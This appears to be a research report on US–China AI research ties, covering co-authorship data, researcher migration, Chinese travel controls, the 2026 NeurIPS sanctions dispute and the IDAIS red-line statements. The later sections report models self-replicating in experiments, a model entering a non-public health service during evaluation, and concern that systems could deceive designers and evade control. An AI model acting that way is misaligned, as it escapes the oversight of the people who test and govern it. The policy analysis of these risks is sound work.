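The null model may set the expected number of joint papers too high for the two largest countries. In its formula each country has a number y, which broadly rises with the country's total, and the expected number of joint papers for a connected pair is 1 / (1 − y₁y₂). Suppose two medium-sized countries have y = 0.9 and two large ones have y = 0.99. The formula gives about 5 joint papers for the two medium-sized countries, about 9 for a medium-sized and a large one, and about 50 for the two large ones. Replacing one medium-sized country with a large one therefore less than doubles the expected number, but then replacing the other multiplies it by more than five.

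Gallo and colleagues find that the largest producers of AI research are mostly diverging from one another, as are the largest producers within Europe. France and Germany are close allies, so political hostility is unlikely to explain any divergence between them. Some of the divergence between the United States and China probably has the same cause as that among friendly countries, whether the cause is the model itself or a tendency of big research systems to work with smaller neighbours.

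The z-scores have a second weakness. Under the same formula, the standard deviation for a pair of large countries is nearly as big as the expected number of joint papers, so two large countries that wrote no papers together would have a z-score of only about −1, which would not normally count as significant. The researchers acknowledge that the model's wide variation makes z-scores smaller. When they corrected for it, the divergence between the United States and China became stronger. They got the same result with a different method, which repeatedly swaps the partners in two randomly chosen collaborations and so keeps every country's total exactly the same.

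The trend's direction therefore looks solid, but its cause is less clear. It began around 2000, long before the American and Chinese governments treated AI as a contest, so hostility cannot explain the early part of the trend. The data on joint papers end in 2021, before most of the current restrictions.

China's own growth is another possible explanation, and *The Securitization of Science* (2026) makes this case for research as a whole. It reports that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields examined, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If American security policy were the main cause, the share should have fallen more in engineering than in psychology. More likely, Chinese researchers had more good colleagues at home. But this explains a falling share of international papers better than it explains Gallo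 and colleagues' result, because their model compares China's foreign partners only with each other.

There is some evidence of a more recent political effect. Li and colleagues found that only about 8 per cent of international collaboration in machine learning was between the United States and China in 2020–2024, well below the figure for AI research as a whole. Only about 5 per cent of all co-author pairs in machine learning worked in different countries. Li and colleagues suspect that worsening relations are responsible, and cite an earlier count in which joint US–China papers on AI quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1 per cent in the last of those years. That was also the first full year of the pandemic. A fall this steep in machine learning alone may also reflect gaps in the records of where authors work. In science as a whole, joint US–China papers began to decline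 sooner. Japanese government analysts whose work ETO discusses found that they fell by 5 per cent in 2021, while all international papers rose by 7 per cent.

### Countries with ties to both

Gallo and colleagues also sorted the 30 most productive countries by whether their ties with the United States and with China had strengthened. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the reverse. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both, and Gallo and colleagues describe such countries as bridges.

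This would help anyone looking for a country to host talks on restraint, as Sweden did for the biologists of the 1960s. But the finding depends on the method used. With the partner-swapping method, no country moved closer to both, and France, Israel and the Netherlands each moved towards only one. The researchers trust their main model more, because the swapping method may not shuffle the largest ties enough. Even if the main model is right, a French laboratory with partners in Boston and Beijing may not have put them in contact with each other.

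### Where leading researchers studied and where they work

Counts of joint papers miss much of the contact between the two countries. They leave out, for example, a Chinese graduate who moves to California and works only with Americans. Studies of careers record such moves. The most recent is *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published with the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026. It continues a series that the think tank MacroPolo began with the 2019 conference.

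In this series, a leading researcher is anyone with a paper at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. The definition is fairly broad, since NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. Ma and Yang examined more than 10,000 of these authors. They counted people as Chinese in origin if their undergraduate degree came from a university in China, and did not record where they were born.

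The table shows their figures for 2022 and 2025 alongside those for 2019, which come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025).

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working for US institutions | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working for Chinese institutions | 11% | 27% | 41% |

The 2019 sample had only 675 people, and Sheehan and Zhuang give slightly different figures for workplaces in 2022, but the changes are too large to be an accident of sampling. The Economist separately found that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. A 2026 dispute over American sanctions at NeurIPS may make later conferences harder to compare.

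More of China's graduates now stay in the country. The share of the Chinese-origin authors working there rose from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025. Ma and Yang attribute this to the growth of China's AI industry and to stricter American visa rules for Chinese graduate students.

The researchers who do move still go almost entirely in one direction. For every author of American origin working in China, 30 of Chinese origin worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. American laboratories also depend on researchers of Chinese origin. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that people of American and Chinese origin together made up 75 per cent of leading researchers at US institutions in 2022. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* put the Chinese graduates alone at 38 per cent, about the same share as the Americans. The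 Chinese share had risen by four points by 2025.

These figures cover whole careers, so they are slow to reflect a fall in arrivals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, measures new arrivals instead. It reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. Fortune (2026) notes that more still arrived than left. However, it is unclear how much this shows about Chinese researchers, because the index does not seem to count China fully. The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool but records highest* gives the index's totals as 220,520 people in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. China would almost certainly rank above India if it were fully counted.

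### Researchers who stayed and researchers who went back

Sheehan and Zhuang followed the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had taken their first degree in China and were then studying or working at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. The number who stayed is high for a period that included a pandemic and a sharp decline in relations between the two countries. The study assigns companies to the country of their headquarters, so a researcher at an American company's laboratory in Beijing could count as having stayed.

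The ten who went back have had considerable influence. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to found Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download and modify. Five others became professors at leading Chinese universities.

A June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart seems to contradict this. They traced the 356 people who wrote the seven main papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Eighty had worked or studied at an American institution, and most of those are now in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions "train researchers who leave". But anyone who writes papers for DeepSeek is likely to live in China, so the sample was bound to contain many people who had returned and very few who had stayed abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang chose their sample before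 anyone had left, so their method is better for estimating how many leave.

The DeepSeek study is more informative about people who never went abroad. Johnston and Zegart could trace the careers of 271 authors, and 145 of them (53.5 per cent) had worked only at Chinese institutions, including 10 of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers. Much of the staff at one of China's strongest laboratories has therefore never worked with Americans in person.

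### American pressure on Chinese researchers

In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of many Chinese and Chinese American scientists. The government ended it in 2022 after heavy criticism. Sheehan and Zhuang write that many of the prominent indictments collapsed on closer examination. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Several engineers also said customs officers had confiscated and searched electronic devices.

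From 2018 the first Trump administration delayed student visas and discussed banning Chinese students altogether, and in 2020 it barred some graduate students and researchers. The pandemic then stopped most travel. At the end of 2025, the number of daily flights between the two countries was still less than 30 per cent of what it had been before the pandemic.

It is difficult to say how much the China Initiative changed. Studies across many disciplines found a sharp rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists leaving the United States, but visa rules, the pandemic and better jobs in China could all have contributed. Established AI researchers mostly stayed. The pressure may have had more effect on students who were still deciding where to go, and on researchers' willingness to work with colleagues in China. Migration figures would not show whether researchers who feared investigation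 kept their American jobs but stopped working with those colleagues.

The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the second Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. It also reports that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants, but that few foreigners have accepted.

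### Chinese limits on travel

Beijing was trying to attract foreigners while making it harder for its own AI specialists to leave. It had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, key university researchers and heads of state companies. Early in 2026 it began requiring some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad.

In September the government extended this to the husbands, wives and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short holidays. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg report that revealed the change. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that this was not a general ban and that officials planned to add more names. It was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone on the list. Officials wanted to stop technical knowledge from leaking abroad, and Bloomberg reported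 that they had become more worried after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI firm, for $2 billion. Beijing later forced Meta to undo the purchase.

A new regulation gives such measures a firmer legal basis. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. The official notice, *《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》9月15日起施行* (孙 and 李, 2026), says only that the regulation's 19 articles specify when citizens may not leave the country. Citizens can be barred from leaving if they break the rules on technology imports and exports in a way that endangers "industrial or technological security", a phrase that analysts consider very broad. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that only actual cases would show outsiders how Beijing used these powers (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

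Beijing now controls the foreign travel of some AI engineers much as it controls travel by its weapons scientists. The people who know most about China's strongest models may therefore be the hardest to meet outside China for talks on restraint. If such an engineer does attend a meeting abroad, foreign colleagues should assume that officials approved the trip. University professors who advise on policy may travel more easily but may know less about what the companies are building.

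### From shared training to shared views on risk

People who train together may come to share standards as well as techniques. Doctoral students spend years with a supervisor and a small group of colleagues, and learn from them what counts as careful or reckless work. Cross similarly expects common training to make expert groups more cohesive.

But a joint paper proves little. Co-authors must share standards of evidence, and probably some beliefs about how AI systems behave, but they may meet none of Haas's other criteria. NeurIPS papers mostly aim to make models more capable, cheaper to run or easier to adapt, and researchers can cooperate on any of these without discussing whether some models should not be built.

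American researchers disagree sharply about the dangers of AI, although many of them trained in the same departments. A doctorate from one of these departments is therefore unlikely to produce agreement between Americans and Chinese. Many people in the 2019 sample also finished their training before today's large models existed, so their teachers had few settled views on such models to pass on. In biology, a doctorate from an American university did not stop He Jiankui from creating the gene-edited babies.

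Yang's company lets anyone download its models, so it cannot withdraw them later. OpenAI and Anthropic employ people with much the same education but keep their leading models closed. The difference may be mostly commercial, since free models help a newer company win users. If so, an employer's interests affect the decision to release a model more than where its researchers studied does.

Ideas can also spread without contact. Some Soviet readers, for example, learned about American theories of arms control from journals. Chinese researchers are much better placed than Americans to learn this way. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) finds that Chinese scientists in all disciplines cite American research far more than Americans cite theirs, and that Americans show almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. So Chinese researchers may know American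 arguments about AI risk fairly well, while Americans could easily miss a Chinese argument for restraint. That would make two parallel communities more likely, with most ideas passing from the American one to the Chinese one.

A survey could separate the effect of training from that of living in a particular country by putting the same questions to Chinese researchers who had never left, those who had returned from the United States, Chinese graduates still working there, and Americans. If the returnees answered more like the Americans than like colleagues who had never left, training might be the reason; if not, employers and national politics would be more likely explanations. People who choose to study abroad may already hold different opinions, so it would be better to question the same students before they leave and again some years after they return.

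The questions would have to be specific. "Are you worried about AI safety?" would be ambiguous because *anquan*, as the nuclear glossary noted, means both safety and security. An American might answer about losing control of a model, and a Chinese colleague about foreign theft of one. It would be more useful to ask whether a company should publish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it should still hold back if a foreign rival did not. The second question matters most for restraint between rivals, but researchers who need official permission to travel would also have the most reason to answer it carefully.

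## The 2026 dispute over sanctions at the NeurIPS conference

In March 2026 NeurIPS, an AI conference, announced that it could not accept papers from institutions under American sanctions. Researchers in several countries objected, Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott, and the organisers apologised within four days. The dispute was about who may publish, not what scientists should withhold. But control of conferences matters for restraint because they are among the few places where AI researchers could enforce it on one another.

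### Why a NeurIPS paper matters

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) began in Denver in 1987 with about 600 scientists. In 2025 it received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290, or about a quarter (NeurIPS, 2025). Nearly 22,000 reviewers assessed the submissions. A non-profit foundation registered in California runs the conference.

Companies recruit at NeurIPS, and KrASIA describes recruiters at the 2025 conference who spoke both English and Chinese. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, places NeurIPS in the top class of its catalogue of recommended conferences and journals. Publications with this recognition help Chinese researchers win grants and promotion.

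Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) examined author affiliations for every paper accepted that year. Tsinghua University in Beijing came first and Google second. Yet the foundation's public list of board members for 2025 included nobody from an institution in mainland China, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis of the dispute.

### The week of 23 March

On Monday 23 March the foundation published its handbook for the 2026 conference. In it, the foundation said that American law prohibited it from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to a search tool of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. The tool searches several lists at once, and most readers took the rule to cover every organisation on them,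 including Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference.

The CCF responded on Wednesday by asking all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to refuse to review for it, according to the text reprinted by the Chinese news site Huanqiu. The CCF also threatened to remove the conference from its catalogue if the organisers did not promptly correct their mistake.

By Thursday evening several researchers had withdrawn. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) names two at the Chinese company Tencent, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, who turned down senior roles in the review process. Jiang Nan, an associate professor at the University of Illinois, declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, also refused to review and called the policy absurd,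 but noted that it did not affect Tan personally. The same day, the Party-led China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) quotes the commentary at length.

On Friday morning CAST announced that it was no longer accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026. It would also stop letting applicants to its own programmes cite papers from that conference as representative works, the papers a researcher puts forward as their best. CAST redirected the travel money to Chinese conferences and to international ones that, in its words, "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars".

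The second measure was narrower than many headlines suggested, because it applied to CAST's programmes and not to every university's promotion committee. CAST also promised to recognise the influence of a NeurIPS paper if a Chinese learned society had assessed it. Still, young researchers could hardly ignore the measure when choosing where to submit a paper.

Soon afterwards, according to Baptista of Reuters, the organisers apologised on the social network X. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the link covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. It replaced the link and rewrote the clause.

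CAST's measures probably did not cause the correction, since they came only hours before it. The CCF's call is a more likely cause, because it had come two days earlier and threatened the supply of both papers and reviewers. But researchers elsewhere were also complaining by then, and if NeurIPS had simply linked to the wrong page, it would have had good reason to fix the mistake anyway.

### Which sanctions applied

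The corrected rule refers only to the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, or SDN list. Two other American lists caused much of the confusion:

| List | What it restricts | Under the corrected NeurIPS rule |
|---|---|---|
| SDN list (Treasury) | Freezes assets and bans Americans from nearly all dealings | Listed bodies and their affiliates cannot submit |
| Chinese military-industrial companies (Treasury), including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC | Bans Americans from trading the companies' securities | Can submit |
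| Entity List (Commerce Department), which Huawei joined in 2019 | Limits exports of American technology | Can submit, unless also on the SDN list |

A ban on buying Huawei's securities does not apply to reviewing a paper by a Huawei engineer. According to Wired's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, the United States likewise limits business with the organisations in the wider database but has no rules about publishing their research.

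News outlets also mixed up the lists. Caixin's automated summary put Huawei on the SDN list, while Yicai Global (2026) wrote that NeurIPS had excluded institutions on the "entity list". Tang reports that about 873 Chinese entities are on the SDN list. If Tang's figure is for the right list, the corrected rule still excludes hundreds of Chinese organisations, though probably few that publish AI research.

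NeurIPS's correction, *Institutional Eligibility*, wrongly places OFAC in the State Department. It also excludes anyone the conference "reasonably believes" to be affiliated with a listed body, which gives the organisers considerable discretion.

American law may not require even the narrower rule. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from countries under embargo, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, but that decision did not concern listed organisations. In a 2024 settlement OFAC accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference need not be a prohibited service, but it attached several conditions. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* finds that no court has decided whether peer review is a prohibited service. American law also exempts "informational materials", though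 the exemption may cover only finished work and not the help an author receives in revising it.

Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born physicist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers should at least say whether they had asked OFAC for a waiver. That seems fair. A lawyer may advise a small foundation not to test the law, but if the organisers answered, members could better see how much of the exclusion came from Washington and how much from the foundation's own caution.

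### Huawei's reviewers in 2019

A similar dispute arose in 2019 at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based engineering society that publishes many of the main computing journals. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, the IEEE stopped the company's employees from reviewing papers. The CCF protested then as well. The IEEE lifted the restriction after the Commerce Department clarified that its export controls did not cover peer review.

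The government created the uncertainty in 2019 and then removed it by issuing a clarification. In 2026 OFAC issued no clarification. The NeurIPS Foundation changed its own reading of the law, and could do so again if officials began to enforce sanctions more strictly. Chinese researchers therefore had some reason to remain worried after the apology.

They also remembered 2019. In the newspaper essay *中国学术界的这次集体发声意义深远* (2026), the Chinese automation researcher Wang Feiyue links that year's episode to the 2026 dispute. He also accuses NeurIPS of accepting papers by Russian scientists in 2025 and then rejecting them because of the scientists' institutions. If this is true, the narrower rule was already excluding people before anyone in China objected to the broader one.

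### After the apology

The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept its measures in place after the correction, and CAST does not appear to have announced an end to them since. It may never need to, because both measures apply only to the 2026 conference. The CCF seems not to have carried out its threat. *Conference Information*, an independent listing of academic meetings, still gives NeurIPS 2026 the CCF's top grade, although the listing could be out of date.

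Chinese researchers had until 6 May to decide whether to submit. One told The Wire China that the choice was difficult because his co-authors worked for institutions with different constraints. Another, who had helped run the review process, said many colleagues would stay away because submitting might look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Both spoke anonymously, which is some evidence of pressure. Others continued to work for the conference, and its organising committee still includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

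The conference grew despite the dispute. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 papers in the main programme, about 50% more than in 2025, and about 35,000 attendees, up from roughly 25,000. The meeting opened in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris. Authors could state which city they preferred, but NeurIPS (2026) warned in August that it could not guarantee anyone's first choice. A Chinese author assigned to Atlanta might have to apply for an American visa.

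These totals do not show that the boycott failed, because NeurIPS could have lost a sizeable share of its Chinese authors and still grown. AI conferences were growing very quickly in 2026. In July, a sister conference in Seoul had more than 20,000 in-person attendees, compared with just over 8,000 attendees in total the year before (ICML 2026). Repeating the count of affiliations that Praas and colleagues made for 2025 would settle the question, especially if it separated authors at Chinese universities from Chinese graduates working abroad.

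There is better evidence of a move towards separate venues, though the move is at an early stage. A scientist involved in a Chinese AI conference told The Wire China that CAST and other national bodies had approached organisers within weeks to discuss making domestic meetings more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote online that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

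But a new conference cannot quickly acquire the reputation that makes a NeurIPS paper valuable. Chinese institutions would also give up much of their influence if they left the existing conferences. At ICLR, another leading AI conference, mainland China accounted for about 44 per cent of the contribution from the top 50 institutions in April, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026).

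### One community or a shared venue

The objections from outside China are the best evidence that AI researchers form one community. Jiang and Tan had nothing obvious to gain from refusing to review. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at an American laboratory, said the original policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive", and he and Roudi were open to moving such conferences out of the United States. Unlike the seismologists of 1959, whose opinions divided by country, researchers in several countries wanted the same thing for much the same reason, the scientific unions' old principle of universality.

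However, official or semi-official bodies organised most of the collective response in China. Two more national societies, for electronics and automation, issued statements. CAST called science "a commonwealth of humanity", but it penalised Chinese scientists who went to an international meeting, and it kept the penalties after the organisers had readmitted Huawei. This suggests that open exchange was not its only concern. Wang Feiyue praised the response as a defence of national "academic sovereignty", a different aim from Zador and Tan's.

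American law similarly constrained the other side. The foundation excluded sanctioned institutions because it thought the government required it to, and it never claimed that they did worse research or behaved unethically. At first it excluded far more of them than necessary. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," an American computer science professor told The Wire China about contacts with Chinese colleagues.

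The researchers do seem to share a norm that nobody should be shut out of a conference, but two governments can make their shared venue difficult to use. People who agree about access may still disagree completely about whether a dangerous method should be presented at a conference, and the dispute did not require the researchers to discuss that question.

### Enforcing restraint through a conference

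The code of ethics in the NeurIPS handbook already contains some rules of restraint. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, and should disclose security flaws responsibly. The organisers can reject a paper, withdraw it after publication, inform the authors' employers and give the authors' names to sister conferences. Few international bodies in AI have penalties that matter as much to an individual researcher.

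The leading conferences could go further and refuse any paper that explains how to remove the safeguards from a model able to help make biological weapons. Reviewers could apply this rule without knowing where the authors work, because submissions are anonymous. This would make it much easier to defend than the sanctions clause, which judged papers by their authors' employers.

Even a rule about content could affect one country more than the other. Leading Chinese companies release their models openly more often than American ones do, so a ban on releasing high-risk models would look to many Chinese researchers like another American restriction, and they would be quicker to suspect one after March 2026.

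They could also get credit elsewhere. When CAST stopped recognising NeurIPS papers, it offered to accept the judgment of Chinese societies instead, and it could do the same for a paper that NeurIPS had refused on safety grounds. But the CCF could strengthen the rule by reserving the top class of its catalogue for conferences that adopted it. It would be more likely to do so if Chinese researchers had helped to write the rule, which would be easier if the NeurIPS board had members from mainland China.

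However, a conference can only review work that authors submit, so it cannot check dangerous results that companies or military laboratories keep secret. The handbook also calls for enough information to let others reproduce the results. This is normally good scientific practice, but a rule of restraint would sometimes have to forbid it.

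## Joint statements and dialogues of American, Chinese and other AI scientists

The NeurIPS dispute left open which AI systems nobody should build. Since 2023, a much smaller group of Chinese and Western scientists has discussed that question at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), private meetings that end with public statements. The scientists have agreed on several limits and presented them to senior Chinese officials. But few people who run AI companies have signed the statements, and it is hard to tell whether the scientists influenced the talks on AI that the American and Chinese governments began in 2026.

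### Five meetings and five statements

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting. Both have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese company Baidu, joined them as hosts. The group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the meeting to 18–20 October 2023, but the organisers give 31 October, which may be when they published the statement.

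The 19 signatories called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, released by Russell's research centre, CHAI, they described AI safety as "a global public good" that governments and companies should pay for. They also recommended that governments define red lines for AI systems, but did not list any.

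The scientists produced the list in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, with Geoffrey Hinton now among them. Its five red lines cover self-replication, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The signatories also wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and to close their markets to countries whose rules failed an international audit. They asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers said the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

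The third meeting, in Venice that September, focused more on institutions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed international agreements for AI emergencies, a framework requiring developers to show that their models were safe, and independent research on verification. Turning to these after red lines was sensible, since red lines are of little use between rivals who cannot check each other's compliance.

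The scientists concentrated on deception by AI systems at Shanghai in July 2025. They wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for mandatory safety tests before and after release, and for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Afterwards they again met senior Chinese officials and executives.

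The most recent meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories predicted that within a year people with very few resources would gain some of a state's hacking abilities, and warned that biological misuse would soon follow. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to put them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to dangerous models, and governments to require companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

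In 2024 the scientists mainly asked leading developers not to build certain things, but by 2026 they were mainly asking governments to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and terrorists. Rival governments can accept that more easily, because neither has to give up an advantage over the other. The London statement would still burden developers. It says delay matters most for open models, which a company cannot recall after release, so it would probably affect Chinese companies more than American ones. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao and Zhang signed anyway, which is modest evidence that they were not simply defending their country's companies.

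The English version of the London text and its official Chinese translation differ slightly. In the English version, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. A difference in the footnote on "non-state actors" could matter more. The English footnote defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that could misuse AI. The Chinese one defines them as actors without a government's authorisation, which would seem to leave out private hackers working for a state.

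### Whether anyone could observe a breach of the red lines

The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), left detection methods for later research and put the burden of proof on developers. Some of the red lines would be much easier to check than others.

**Replication and improvement.** A model must not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Because the rule forbids the ability, a model could breach it before copying anything, and somebody would have to test the model to find out. Anyone can test a model that is free to download, but only the company and the people it invites can test a closed one. Foreigners could therefore check many Chinese models more easily than the leading American ones. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University under Pan Xudong, who later signed the Shanghai statement, reported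 that models from Meta and Alibaba had made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials respectively. The researchers had told the models to do it and supplied the tools, so a company could reply that humans had approved and helped. The rule is even harder to apply to self-improvement if a model designs its successor and an engineer only approves the plan.

**Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly" increase its power and influence. A company's own records might show that a model had given itself extra permissions, but outsiders rarely see those records. They might also disagree about what "unduly" means. For example, a model that rents more computers to finish a job has gained resources, but its owner may welcome that.

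**Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Researchers can measure this by giving one group a model and another only the internet, then comparing what they produce. The London signatories cite controlled studies of this kind in which models substantially helped people write virology protocols. Some models may therefore have crossed the red line already, depending on what "substantially" means. The signatories did not say so, and their statement does not use the term "red line".

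**Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to autonomously carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. Victims would notice the losses, but might not know whether a person had directed the attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that this happened during internal training and evaluation, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The model evidently could break in, but the known harm was small, so people could still disagree about whether it violated this rule.

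**Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four red lines. Testers can catch a model that deceives them badly or only occasionally, but one that always succeeded would look safe, which would make the tests for the other red lines unreliable.

A rival government faces the further problem that it must either trust the company's tests or run its own. Seismologists could record a foreign nuclear test from their own country, but a closed model in a foreign data centre gives off no comparable signal. The scientists in Shanghai called for "verifiable" red lines, which suggests that they saw this difficulty. If companies published their safety budgets, the spending target would be the easiest of the Beijing demands to check, although the companies would probably argue about what counts as safety spending.

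### Who signed and who did not

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements with their posts. Only five people worked for companies that train large general-purpose models:

| Statement | Signatories from such companies |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | None |
| Beijing, 2024 | Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance |
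| Venice, 2024 | Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI; Sam Bowman, researcher at Anthropic |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Zhu Yibo, co-founder of StepFun; Sam Bowman again |

At most four of the signatories directed the training of leading models, and all four worked for Chinese companies. The number may be three, because it is unclear from Li's title how much control he had over ByteDance's largest models. None of the four signed more than once. No signatory directed such training for an American company, since Bowman is a member of Anthropic's technical staff and Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, was an outside adviser to xAI. Nobody on the lists worked for OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI.

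These absences matter because a professor cannot delay a company's model. The physicists who discussed missile defence at Pugwash did not control the factories either, but some of them had access to the governments that decided whether to build missile defences. With AI, a company often decides whether to build a model before any government does.

Chinese signatories tend to be closer to the state than their Western colleagues. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 15 worked in China, including five at Tsinghua and two at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which has direct government ties. Fu Ying, who has signed three statements, is a former vice foreign minister. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, another frequent signatory, sat on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting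 but is not listed as a signatory, though two of his researchers are. Most of the American signatories came from universities and non-profit organisations, and none listed a current government post.

Because of these ties, the signatures, like other statements by Chinese scientists, are better evidence of what the Chinese government will tolerate than of what the signatories privately believe. The ties may also give a Chinese signatory a better chance than an American one of reaching an official.

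The organisers' accounts of the meetings do not mention any laboratory that withheld or delayed a model because of a joint statement. A delay alone would not show that a joint norm had worked. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing its Mythos model's hacking ability, released it only to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. The London signatories recommended almost the same practice that month. Anthropic had reason enough to restrict the model without any agreement between scientists, and the signatories may well have been endorsing something they had just seen.

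Zhipu is a more promising case. In May 2024, two months after its chief executive signed the red lines, the company made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. But American and European companies that had sent nobody to Beijing made the same commitments, so Zhipu might have made them even if its chief executive had not signed the red lines. The evidence would be far stronger if Zhipu held back a model and gave the red lines as its reason.

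### Research agendas, a scientific report and a call for prohibition

Other joint texts have attracted more signatures, usually because their demands are weaker. After a conference in Singapore in April 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It sets out research that would make AI safer, such as better audits and ways to estimate the risk of losing control of a system. A company can support such research without limiting what it builds. The Singapore government organised a second conference in May 2026, and the contributors to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include Pan and a Huawei employee, as well as Tan Zhi Xuan, who had refused to review for NeurIPS that spring. The Huawei employee's involvement is notable because the company's engineers rarely appear in such groups and because NeurIPS had briefly seemed to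 exclude them.

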